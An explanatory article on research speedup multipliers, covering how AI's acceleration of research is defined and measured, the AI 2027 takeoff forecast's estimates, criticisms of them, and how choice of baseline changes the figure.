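# Research speedup multipliers: measuring how much AI accelerates science

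## What a research speedup multiplier measures

A research speedup multiplier is the factor by which research advances faster with artificial intelligence (AI) than it would without it. Forecasters apply it mostly to AI research itself, where better systems may help to build their successors, but the same ratio works for chemistry or drug development:

research speedup multiplier = pace of progress with AI ÷ pace of progress in a stated case without that AI

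A research speedup multiplier compares the pace of research with AI to the pace without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as the number of weeks an AI company would need, without any AI newer than 2024, to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with newer AI. If the company would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a multiplier below 1 means that it slows research down. Since the multiplier is a rate, its effect depends on how long it lasts. A year at 1.5 yields eighteen months' worth of progress, and work that would take four years without AI takes about ten months at a constant 5.

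### Why forecasters want a number

Many forecasts about AI research concern a milestone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor unaided. If no system can do this by then, research might be running at its old pace or at three times that pace, and the missed milestone would not show which.

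The difference matters because AI can speed up research before it automates every task, and tracking only full automation would miss that speedup. Davidson (2023) estimates its size in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research process and at least matches what people produced on them, the researchers can put all their time into the other half, and the output of every task doubles. In general, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies research effort by at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 for a fifth of the tasks and 4 for three quarters. Davidson's upper estimates for the same shares, which let AI do far more of the automated work than people ever did, are about 2 and 60. These are short-run figures, and limits on equipment or computing power can make the actual multipliers lower.

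Research is also only partly automated today. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI researchers that carry out the whole process of research and development (R&D). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a test of decisions in AI research in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that as AI replaces people on a growing share of tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the next round of research. On that account, the multiplier rises as automation increases, so it would be useful to measure it during the rise.

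Some forecasting questions already have this form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to soon make six years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in two years. That would be three times the earlier pace, but the baseline is the recent past rather than a present without AI.

### Where the measure comes from

The idea that automation can speed up research by degrees comes from growth economics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the production of new ideas as a set of tasks, some done by machines and others by people. When machines take over more tasks, the same researchers concentrate on the rest. For example, 100 people spread evenly over 100 tasks work one to a task, but once machines do 90 of the tasks, they work ten to a task. The economists also assume that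 a surplus on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another, so the scarcity of human researchers continues to limit the production of new ideas.

Davidson built this mechanism into a forecasting model of AI "takeoff", the transition from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In the simulations, help from AI shortened this transition by a factor of about 2.5. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* contains, in effect, an early version of the multiplier. Davidson measures "cognitive output" by the number of remote human workers who would make the same progress in the same time, and defines AI's "value add" as the output of people and AI together divided by the output of people without any AI newer than 2020. Takeoff could then be defined as the time this ratio takes to rise from 2 to 10. Davidson liked that this definition doesn't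 depend on an arbitrary level of capability, but conceded that the ratio would be hard to observe. Value add is measured in workers, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier is measured in weeks. Doubling the number of workers seldom halves the time needed, so a value add of 2 would usually mean a multiplier below 2.

### Four quantities that go by the name of speedup

Much of the confusion about AI and research comes from using one word for four things. A *task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. An *output gain* is how much more work of a given kind a person or team finishes in a fixed time with AI. A *value gain* is how much more the work done in that time is worth. The *research speedup multiplier* compares the pace of the research as a whole with and without AI.

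The members of a hypothetical team at an AI company each work 40 hours a week, with 20 hours spent on code for experiments and 20 on everything else, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results. They then start using a coding agent, which lets them finish any given piece of code in a ninth of the time, a task speedup of 9. The rest of their work goes no faster.

The researchers can now code nine times as fast, but they do not write nine times as much code. Code is plentiful and they lack time to think about it, so they cut coding from 20 hours a week to 10 and raise the time for everything else from 20 hours to 30. They produce 4.5 times as much code, because they work nine times as fast for half as long. They work no faster on everything else, so the extra hours raise that output by a factor of 1.5.

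The value of the week's work depends on how well extra code can substitute for missing thought. Suppose that value follows the harmonic mean of the two outputs, an average that gives more weight to the scarcer one. The value gain is then 2 ÷ (1/4.5 + 1/1.5) = 2.25, and the split of 10 and 30 hours is also the best the team could choose. This formula is one case of the production functions in an analysis by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems and studies their effect on productivity.

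Experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI progress, in which the overall speedup is the acceleration of research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. Because the team's computing power hasn't grown, its multiplier is 2.25^0.55, or about 1.56, and a year's research now takes about 33 weeks. The company could truthfully announce a speedup of 9, 4.5, 2.25 or 1.56, depending on what it measured.

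Estimates for real researchers also vary with what is measured. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that coding used to take half of working time and that the new code is as good as the old, Kwa estimates from this figure that a researcher's overall output rose by a factor of about 2.8 and the pace of R&D by about 1.8. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was 3 for speed but between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording of the question.

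Part of this gap arises because AI changes which tasks people do. The imaginary team's old week had 20 hours of code and 20 of other work, and would take 22.2 hours with the agent, a ratio of 1.8. Its new week takes 40 hours with the agent and would take 120 without it, 90 of them for code, a ratio of 3. The value gain of 2.25 lies between these two ratios. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, shows that this ordering holds generally for people who divide their time to get the most value and who judge correctly how much AI helps them. The reasoning comes from price index theory, which addresses the same problem when shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper. Real people misjudge how much AI helps them, so the ordering can fail in practice.

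Asking researchers how long last week's work would have taken without AI therefore tends to produce the highest of the three figures. That work may include tasks that nobody would have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". For example, an interactive dashboard that used to take a week and now takes an hour has a task speedup of 40, but it may hardly help the project.

### Turning percentages into multipliers

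Studies often report a percentage change in the time a task takes. The equivalent speedup multiplier is 1 divided by the new time as a fraction of the old time.

| Reported change in time | Calculation | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1 ÷ 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 18% less | 1 ÷ 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 50% less | 1 ÷ 0.50 | 2 |
| 80% less | 1 ÷ 0.20 | 5 |
| 90% less | 1 ÷ 0.10 | 10 |

The 19% slowdown is METR's result for experienced open-source developers in early 2025. Increasing the time saved from 80% to 90% doubles the speedup from 5 to 10, while increasing it from 10% to 20% raises the speedup only from 1.11 to 1.25. Small errors in a large time saving therefore become large errors in the multiplier. Taking 80% less time is a speedup of 5, but producing 80% more output is a gain of only 1.8. A percentage change in output needs no division, since 30% more work in the same hours is an output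 gain of 1.3.

A converted figure still applies only to the tasks it came from. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that people finish tasks in 80% less time with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which is a fivefold speedup. Because those tasks made up only about 11% of work, weighted by wages, the productivity gain for the economy came to roughly 17%. METR thinks even that is probably too high, since people give a chatbot the tasks it does well.

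### The unit of progress in AI research

Calculating the ratio of two paces of progress requires a unit of progress. For AI research, the usual unit is computing power, or "compute". *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in turning a fixed amount of compute into more capable AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for algorithmic progress by measuring both how much the compute needed for a given capability falls and how much capability rises for a given amount of compute.

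*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software, so a training run of 10^25 operations in 2025 would count as 10^26 in 2020 terms.

Because this kind of progress compounds, the multiplier divides the time a given gain takes rather than multiplying the yearly gain. If algorithmic efficiency would triple every year without AI, a multiplier of 2 makes it triple every six months, so it grows ninefold in a year rather than sixfold.

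A multiplier can also refer either to algorithms alone or to effective compute, which combines algorithmic progress with raw compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years algorithms contributed more than four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and raw compute seven, for a total of about eleven. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress throughout that decade without changing the growth of raw compute, the total would have been about fifteen, which is a multiplier of 2 for algorithms but only about 1.4 for effective compute. The same study finds that some innovations yield larger gains at larger scales and that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference, so effective compute is a less precise unit than it looks.

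### Why studies assign AI by chance

Every quantity in this section compares what happened with something that did not happen, and no one can observe the same team spending the same week both with and without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be badly misleading because of what economists call a selection effect. Suppose AI users fix a typical software bug in 2 hours and non-users take 3, which suggests a task speedup of 1.5. If the users are simply quicker programmers who would have needed 2.2 hours without AI, the real speedup is 1.1.

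A randomized trial removes this bias by letting chance decide who uses AI, or on which tasks. When randomizing by task, the researchers list the tasks in advance and randomly choose whether the developer may use AI on each one. Hard and easy tasks then split roughly evenly between the two groups, as do good and bad days, and the balance improves as the number of tasks grows. If the average times differ by more than chance would explain, AI is the cause.

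Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, cost less to run than trials. But Chan and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far benchmark scores carry over to productivity at work, and that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and not the choice of research ideas. A trial observes real work, but it usually measures only the task speedup for the tasks it includes, and nobody can randomize a whole company's year of research. Estimating the speedup of a company's research from task speedups requires a model of how the research fits together.

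Random assignment also doesn't correct for bias in who agrees to take part. In a follow-up to its 2025 trial, METR (2026) found that more developers were declining to join because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helped those developers most, the study missed the largest speedups, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low.

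## How scenario models define and estimate the multiplier

Trials can only test existing AI, so to estimate how much future systems would speed up research, forecasters have to reason about how the work fits together and ask researchers what they would expect. Kokotajlo and Lifland did both for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds an AI in March 2027 that can do all its coding, and a superintelligence by December. Their *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long it would take to get from the first to the second, and the result depends heavily on the multiplier.

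### Two projects and four milestones

Scenario models measure the multiplier in weeks of work by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. In one, the staff use AI to speed up algorithmic progress. In the other, they can't use AI for this, except in a few ways such as running experiments on AI models. Neither version may increase its compute by more than about 1%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. They leave out growth in compute because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips take a long time to produce in quantity. They attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute, so a multiplier of 5 would make AI improve only about three times as fast overall.

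They estimate the multiplier at four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, at a level far above the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, at a level far above the best human | 2,000 |

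The full definitions also cover speed and compute. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best human coder. The two kinds of AI researcher must meet the same requirements for research as a whole. "Far above" means that the ratio of the AI's ability to the best human's is the square of the ratio of the best human's ability to the median one's. If the best researcher at a company were three times as good as the median, a superintelligent AI researcher would be nine times as good as the best.

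### A multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments (which includes interpreting the results) and carrying them out. A superhuman coder carries out the experiments while human scientists continue to choose them. They assume coding would become about 100 times faster because the AI is much faster than the best human coder, better than the average one and able to run as many copies. Research as a whole would speed up far less, since experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss what the results mean.

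Most of the remaining gain comes from using faster coding to get more out of scarce computing power. An AI company normally divides its chips among several teams. If it gave one team all of them instead of a fifth, that team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. With nearly instant coding, the same chips might make the team five times as fast, so the company would do better to concentrate them on its most promising project. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this flexibility would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. They make similar guesses for three other gains and one loss. Each midpoint below is a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high figures.

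| Source of the change | Guessed range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most promising project | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 |
| Blind spots that identical AI copies share | 0.8–1 | 0.89 |
| Product | 1.9–18 | 5.8 |

Their own simulation also gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. This range is narrower than the one in the table because the five guesses are unlikely to all be too high or all too low. They settled on 5 after considering some uses of AI that the list omits and bottlenecks it may have missed. They describe the result as "just a guess", and no measurement supports any of the five ranges.

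### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland made three estimates for an AI that does all of the research. For the first, they extended the list of factors, starting from 5 and multiplying by further gains from setting priorities, debugging and running smaller or more elaborate experiments, and by a larger penalty for lack of diversity. They also added two factors for better "research taste", which is skill in choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The product was 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. They set this estimate aside because it seemed too high.

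A survey cited by Kokotajlo and Lifland suggests that listing sources of speedup separately and multiplying them produces high estimates. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the overall speedup from a large AI workforce, then the speedup from each source. Their overall estimates averaged about 5, but their estimates for the individual sources multiplied to about 14. This also casts doubt on the multiplier for the superhuman coder, which comes from the same kind of list and isn't supported by a survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the implausible 417 as a reason 5 may be too high.

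The stepwise estimate begins by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. Their computers don't speed up, so for each hour of thought they have only a thirtieth of the compute. To find out how much this would hurt, Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on two informal polls:

- On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times.
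- On Slack, six AI safety researchers answered the same question, with a median of 1.18. They also estimated their pace with a tenth of their compute, and the median was 0.6 of the current pace.

Researchers at leading AI companies use more compute than the people in these polls, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the estimated pace of research with a tenth of the compute from 0.6 to 0.4 of the normal pace. They then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the compute and got 0.22. Multiplying this by 30 gave 6.6, which they rounded to 7.

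Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the scenario until it matched the milestone. They guessed that having 30 times as many workers, who could watch every experiment and plan the next one more carefully, would multiply the pace by 3. Raising all the workers to the level of the best would multiply it by 2.5, a figure based on the answers of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median researchers. Real companies already have some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took half of this gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25. Finally, a workforce of near-identical copies would lose some diversity of thought, which they guessed would multiply the pace by between about 0.25 and 0.95, with a midpoint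 near 0.5. The result is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, or about 26.

The published arithmetic contains a small error. The formula for a thirtieth of the compute, 0.4 raised to the power log 30 ÷ log 10, gives 0.26, not 0.22. Correcting it would raise the final figure from 26 to about 29. Using 0.4 instead of the poll's median of 0.6 matters much more, because the median would have given a multiplier of about 50.

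The survey estimate starts from the five employees' overall answers, which ranged from about 1.5 to 20 and averaged 5. The employees had imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average because the question concerned AI progress as a whole and they wanted the speedup in algorithms alone. They then multiplied by 2.5 because their milestone has copies of the best researcher rather than of everyone. The result is 25, or 24 in their simulation, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

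They chose 25 mainly because the stepwise and survey estimates agreed closely, which surprised them. However, both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Only the stepwise estimate includes a penalty for lost diversity, although the survey estimate also assumes that copies of the best researcher replace a varied staff. Applying the same penalty to the survey estimate would have reduced it from 24 to about 12.

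The two highest multipliers also depend on the eight friends' estimates. Considering research taste alone, the friends put the gap between the best and median researchers at a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by another 8 as a rough allowance for one more similar jump. They argue that skill at AI research shows no sign of levelling off among the best humans, but nobody has data on researchers better than that.

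The definition starts to fail when multipliers are very large. Some discoveries may be beyond human researchers however long they work, so the number of weeks needed without AI would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this problem and do not know how to resolve it. They suggest reading a very large figure, such as the multiplier of 1,000,000 that their scenario reaches by 2035, as a kind of average over fields where the speedup is about 1,000 and fields where it has no limit.

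### From human-only years to calendar time

To turn multipliers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI and with a fixed supply of compute. They then divide this time by the multiplier. Because the multiplier rises along the way, they interpolate exponentially, so that it grows by the same factor with each equal share of the work. If people alone would need *H* years, and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, then

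calendar years = *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take people four years. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, the formula gives 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61, or about 0.4 years. The published median is 0.3 because Kokotajlo and Lifland also see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which leaves no gap to cross. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years. The formula also reproduces their medians for the later steps:

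| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 | 0.34 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

More than a century of human research fits into about a year. In the full simulation, a superhuman coder in March 2027 leads to artificial superintelligence by April 2028 at the median, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty about how long the steps would take humans without AI. For the last step alone, the 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years, depending on how quickly returns to research effort diminish.

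The simulation treats the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. Halving all of them would double every calendar time in the table. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their median estimates were 0.55 years for the step to a superhuman AI researcher and one year for the next step.

### Criticisms and replies

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, called the forecast thorough but did not accept it as evidence for any particular date. Most of its guesses build on earlier guesses, with few independent checks, so confidence in the final result should be much lower than in any single step. Newman also doubted that AI could speed up every part of AI development, which includes cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. The forecast hardly discusses these tasks. By Amdahl's law, the parts of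 a process that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole. Newman wrote that this limit often starts to matter at speedups as small as 2, and that the forecast speedup of 2,000 is possible only if no activity lags behind.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that research can more than double its pace even if researchers spend half their time on work that AI doesn't speed up, provided AI chooses much better experiments. Newman replied that they were treating progress as the product of two factors, when it depends on many activities. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire later than the ability to carry them out.

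In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt argued that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman coder must outperform every research engineer at every engineering task, including the one AI finds hardest, so no engineering task can remain a bottleneck. Newman accepted this in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research once AI had reached a milestone. Newman added that milestones this demanding may take longer to reach. Greenblatt's reading makes the multiplier of 5 more plausible, but for an AI that is harder to build. Because that AI must excel at every engineering task, the multiplier is little guide to the speedup from today's AI, which is very good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

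Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe. One commenter suggested imagining a company with OpenAI's compute but only 300 mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times more slowly. If that company would progress far more slowly than OpenAI, the commenter argued, then having far more and far better researchers should speed up progress to a similar degree. Newman answered that model development might depend on activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. Neither side could settle this, because nobody had published a full list of the work that goes into a new model. Lifland had spent time on such a list while developing the scenario but had not found it very useful.

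Newman's other objection was that complex projects usually take longer than planned. The forecasters' side conceded that this bias could affect their dates, but one respondent reported recently making the opposite mistake and moving a median date for human-level AI from about 2060 to about 2031 within three years.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model. It calls the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and calculates it, where the earlier forecast had put in a separate guess for each milestone. The calculation has several stages:

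1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model combines human and AI labour across all these tasks, and plentiful work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.
2. Many coders working side by side achieve less than one coder working proportionally faster. By default, the model takes roughly the square root of the gain in coding labour to allow for this.
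3. Faster coding and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. If compute stays the same, even unlimited coding can raise this number only so far.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by the quality of research taste, gives the total research effort. AI raises the average level of taste as it replaces the researchers it outperforms.

The multiplier reflects how much AI adds to this research effort. At the start of 2026, the model's median assumption was that AI helped with coding as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers would. The model takes the square root of that number, which gives a coding speedup of about 1.3. With Lifland's settings, the speedup for software research as a whole was only 1.1.

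The new model also corrects some of the old timelines model's methods for estimating speedups before the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithmic efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, while the new model allows for improvements becoming harder to find. The old model also had a bug in how it interpolated the multiplier between current AI and the superhuman coder, which made the values in between too high. With median settings, the predicted date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of these five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one came from treating experimental compute as a separate input.

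The AI Futures Project, the group behind both models, also lowered its estimate of the multiplier for early 2025. According to Newman's summary, the April 2025 forecast had put the multiplier at that time between 1.03 and 1.3. After METR's trial came out later that year, showing that AI had slowed experienced developers down, the group concluded that AI's contribution in late 2025 was only about as large as it had believed it to be in early 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives this revision as the main reason the multiplier was behind the scenario's schedule. One of the forecasters explained on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, that the low score for this prediction mostly reflected a changed view of the speedup's size, not its growth rate.

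### Forecasting from coding speedups

The December model estimated when coding would be fully automated by extrapolating METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the result depended too much on whether this trend was itself accelerating. Changing one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR suggested that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work might narrow the range.

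In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a method of this kind that gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the speedup that AI provides to software engineers at leading AI companies. The forecasters subtract 1 from this figure, so that zero means no speedup, and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. They extrapolate this trend to the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

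Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the speedup's excess over 1, and a speedup of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until the spring of 2028.

The present value of 2 is a compromise between very different pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo took a rough lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered biased downwards. Anthropic employees reported an average speedup of 4 in April 2026. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all AI research labour, not just coding. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that labour speedup would make research about 1.3 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

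The arrival date depends heavily on the starting value. With the other two estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in about 13 months if the current speedup is 4 and in about 44 months if it is 1.04. The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. But part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the earlier figure is the median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought the growth was slower.

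The forecasters made similar extrapolations from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. They found this encouraging, though they had chosen the parameters for all three themselves. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the simple coding model's results before he set the parameters for coding speedups. They also compared actual events with *AI 2027* and found that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

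The August version makes two other changes that affect the multiplier. A company now has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The August version also drops the assumption that current progress is as slow as it would be with human researchers alone. That assumption caused little error while AI contributed almost nothing, but once AI speeds up research noticeably, the observed trend already includes some of its help. Adding AI's full speedup to that trend would count this help twice and make the Automated Coder appear too early.

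## Choosing what AI-assisted research is compared with

The double counting that the AI Futures Project wanted to avoid is a mistake about a multiplier's baseline, which is the case without AI or with older AI. Other choices of baseline can change a multiplier just as much, even when everyone agrees how fast the research is going.

Suppose a research team makes 12 advances a year with current AI. It would make 8 with last year's tools and 4 with no AI, and teams in its field historically made 3. Its multiplier is 1.5 against last year's tools, 3 against no AI and 4 against the historical rate. Readers can't interpret a reported multiplier of 3 unless they know which of these comparisons it uses.

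Two more baselines need further assumptions. The team might make 6 advances with the best tools of 2024. The figure of 4 without AI may apply only to the first year, while people relearn how to do things by hand, and they might make 5 once they have readjusted.

| Baseline | Advances a year | Multiplier | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's tools | 8 | 1.5 | How much did the newest AI add? |
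| No AI newer than 2024 | 6 | 2 | How much has AI added since 2024? |
| No AI, after time to readjust | 5 | 2.4 | How much does the team gain from having AI at all? |
| No AI, just after losing it | 4 | 3 | How much would the team lose if its AI stopped working? |
| Historical rate | 3 | 4 | How much faster is research than it used to be, for any reason? |

The historical rate is the easiest baseline to observe, but using it mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that has changed. The team made 3 advances in the past and makes 12 now with AI, which gives a speedup of 4. Without AI it would make 4 today, perhaps because it has more staff or better equipment, so AI accounts for only a factor of 3. The historical comparison can also understate AI's contribution. If the field's easy problems were used up and the team could now make only 2 advances without AI, the comparison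 would still give 4 when AI's real contribution was a factor of 6.

Comparing AI only with last year's tools can hide growth in the total speedup. If each year's AI made research 1.5 times as fast as the previous year's, a company would report a multiplier of 1.5 every year, while its multiplier against the original tools rose to 2.25 after two years and about 3.4 after three.

The measured increase in merged code per person at Anthropic depends heavily on the baseline. Kwa puts the amount at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. That last figure is only 3.2 times the level of two quarters earlier and 1.4 times that of the previous quarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a factor of 8, but compares it with 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. These can't both be exact, because output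 began to climb in 2025 and including that year raises the average.

### The rules behind the AI 2027 multiplier

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland set rules for the two imaginary projects that their multiplier compares, one with AI and one without.

A company that develops language models would have nothing to study without them, so the without-AI project may still use AI in a "static role", either as the subject of experiments or as a fixed part of training, for instance to generate training data. It may not use AI to improve the training process or to devise, choose or carry out experiments. A new model therefore raises the multiplier if it redesigns the pipeline, but not if it only produces better data in an existing one, because that helps both projects. This distinction will be hard to make for an AI agent that adjusts the data as it works.

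Another rule fixes the number of staff and the amount of compute used in the comparison. Without it, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people. For example, a company's 1,000 researchers might make 100 advances a year with AI and 10 without it, a multiplier of 10. Because AI does nearly all the work, the company could dismiss 900 of them and still make 99 advances a year. The remaining 100 would make only 3 without AI, so the multiplier would rise to 33, even though the AI is the same and research has slowed slightly.

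Buying chips can have a similar effect, because AI can make better use of very large amounts of compute than people can. If the original company doubled its chips, it might make 180 advances with AI but only 13 without, because its staff could not design experiments fast enough to keep the chips busy. The multiplier would rise from 10 to about 14. Research would be faster in this case, even though the AI had not improved.

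Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid both problems by giving the two projects the same staff and compute, set at the levels the fictional OpenBrain would reach if its past growth continued and nobody automated research. To calculate another company's multiplier, they keep OpenBrain's staff and compute and change only the AI. The multiplier then depends on the company's AI, and its dismissals and purchases affect neither side of the ratio.

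This makes the multiplier less realistic. A small company with OpenBrain's AI and a tenth of its chips would get OpenBrain's multiplier, regardless of how much the AI sped up the small company's own research. Over time, the baseline also becomes less like any real workforce. If staff numbers had been growing by 50% a year before automation, the without-AI project would have about five times its starting staff after four years, and the company may never have hired most of those people. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn against applying the multiplier to the staff a company actually has. They call their solution the "least bad" they have found and ask for better ones.

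The rules are probably worth this drawback for forecasting, because forecasters need a multiplier that changes only when the AI does. A company that wants to measure its own research could use a simpler method and compare research with and without AI, assuming in both cases the staff and chips it had on a stated date. This would also prevent dismissals from raising the multiplier, and the baseline would use real staff.

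### When people stop working without AI

The case without AI becomes more hypothetical as people come to rely on AI. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Skills fade with disuse, and organisations also change as they adopt the tools. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels. If OpenAI's coding agents stopped working tomorrow, its researchers would also lack some of the human help that the agents replaced.

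This drift can raise a multiplier even if AI doesn't improve. If the imaginary team's skills declined until it would make only 3 advances in its first year without AI, instead of 4, its multiplier against a sudden loss of AI would rise from 3 to 4. Its multiplier against a readjusted workforce would stay at 2.4, so that baseline better measures what AI contributes. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly adopt this baseline by giving any new researchers in their without-AI project time to adapt to the company.

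But a workforce that has readjusted to working without AI is also the hardest baseline to observe, since a company would have to take AI away from a team for months. METR has struggled to recruit developers willing to do even single tasks without it. For now, surveys can rely on people's memories instead. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey had on average been programming for 12 years and using AI for it for only 19 months, so most could remember working without it. Researchers who start their careers now won't have that experience to compare with.

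Researchers can get around this by comparing each generation of AI with the previous one while people still know how to use both, then multiplying the results. Statisticians link price indices across years in the same way. Developers who would refuse to work without AI might also accept last year's model for a few weeks. But errors multiply too, so if each of five yearly comparisons is 10% too high, the combined estimate is 61% too high.

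### Different projects and different workers

People without AI would also choose different work, so researchers have to specify which projects a baseline covers. For example, the team whose coding agent made it nine times as fast at writing code had an overall speedup of 1.8 on its old mix of work and 3 on its new one.

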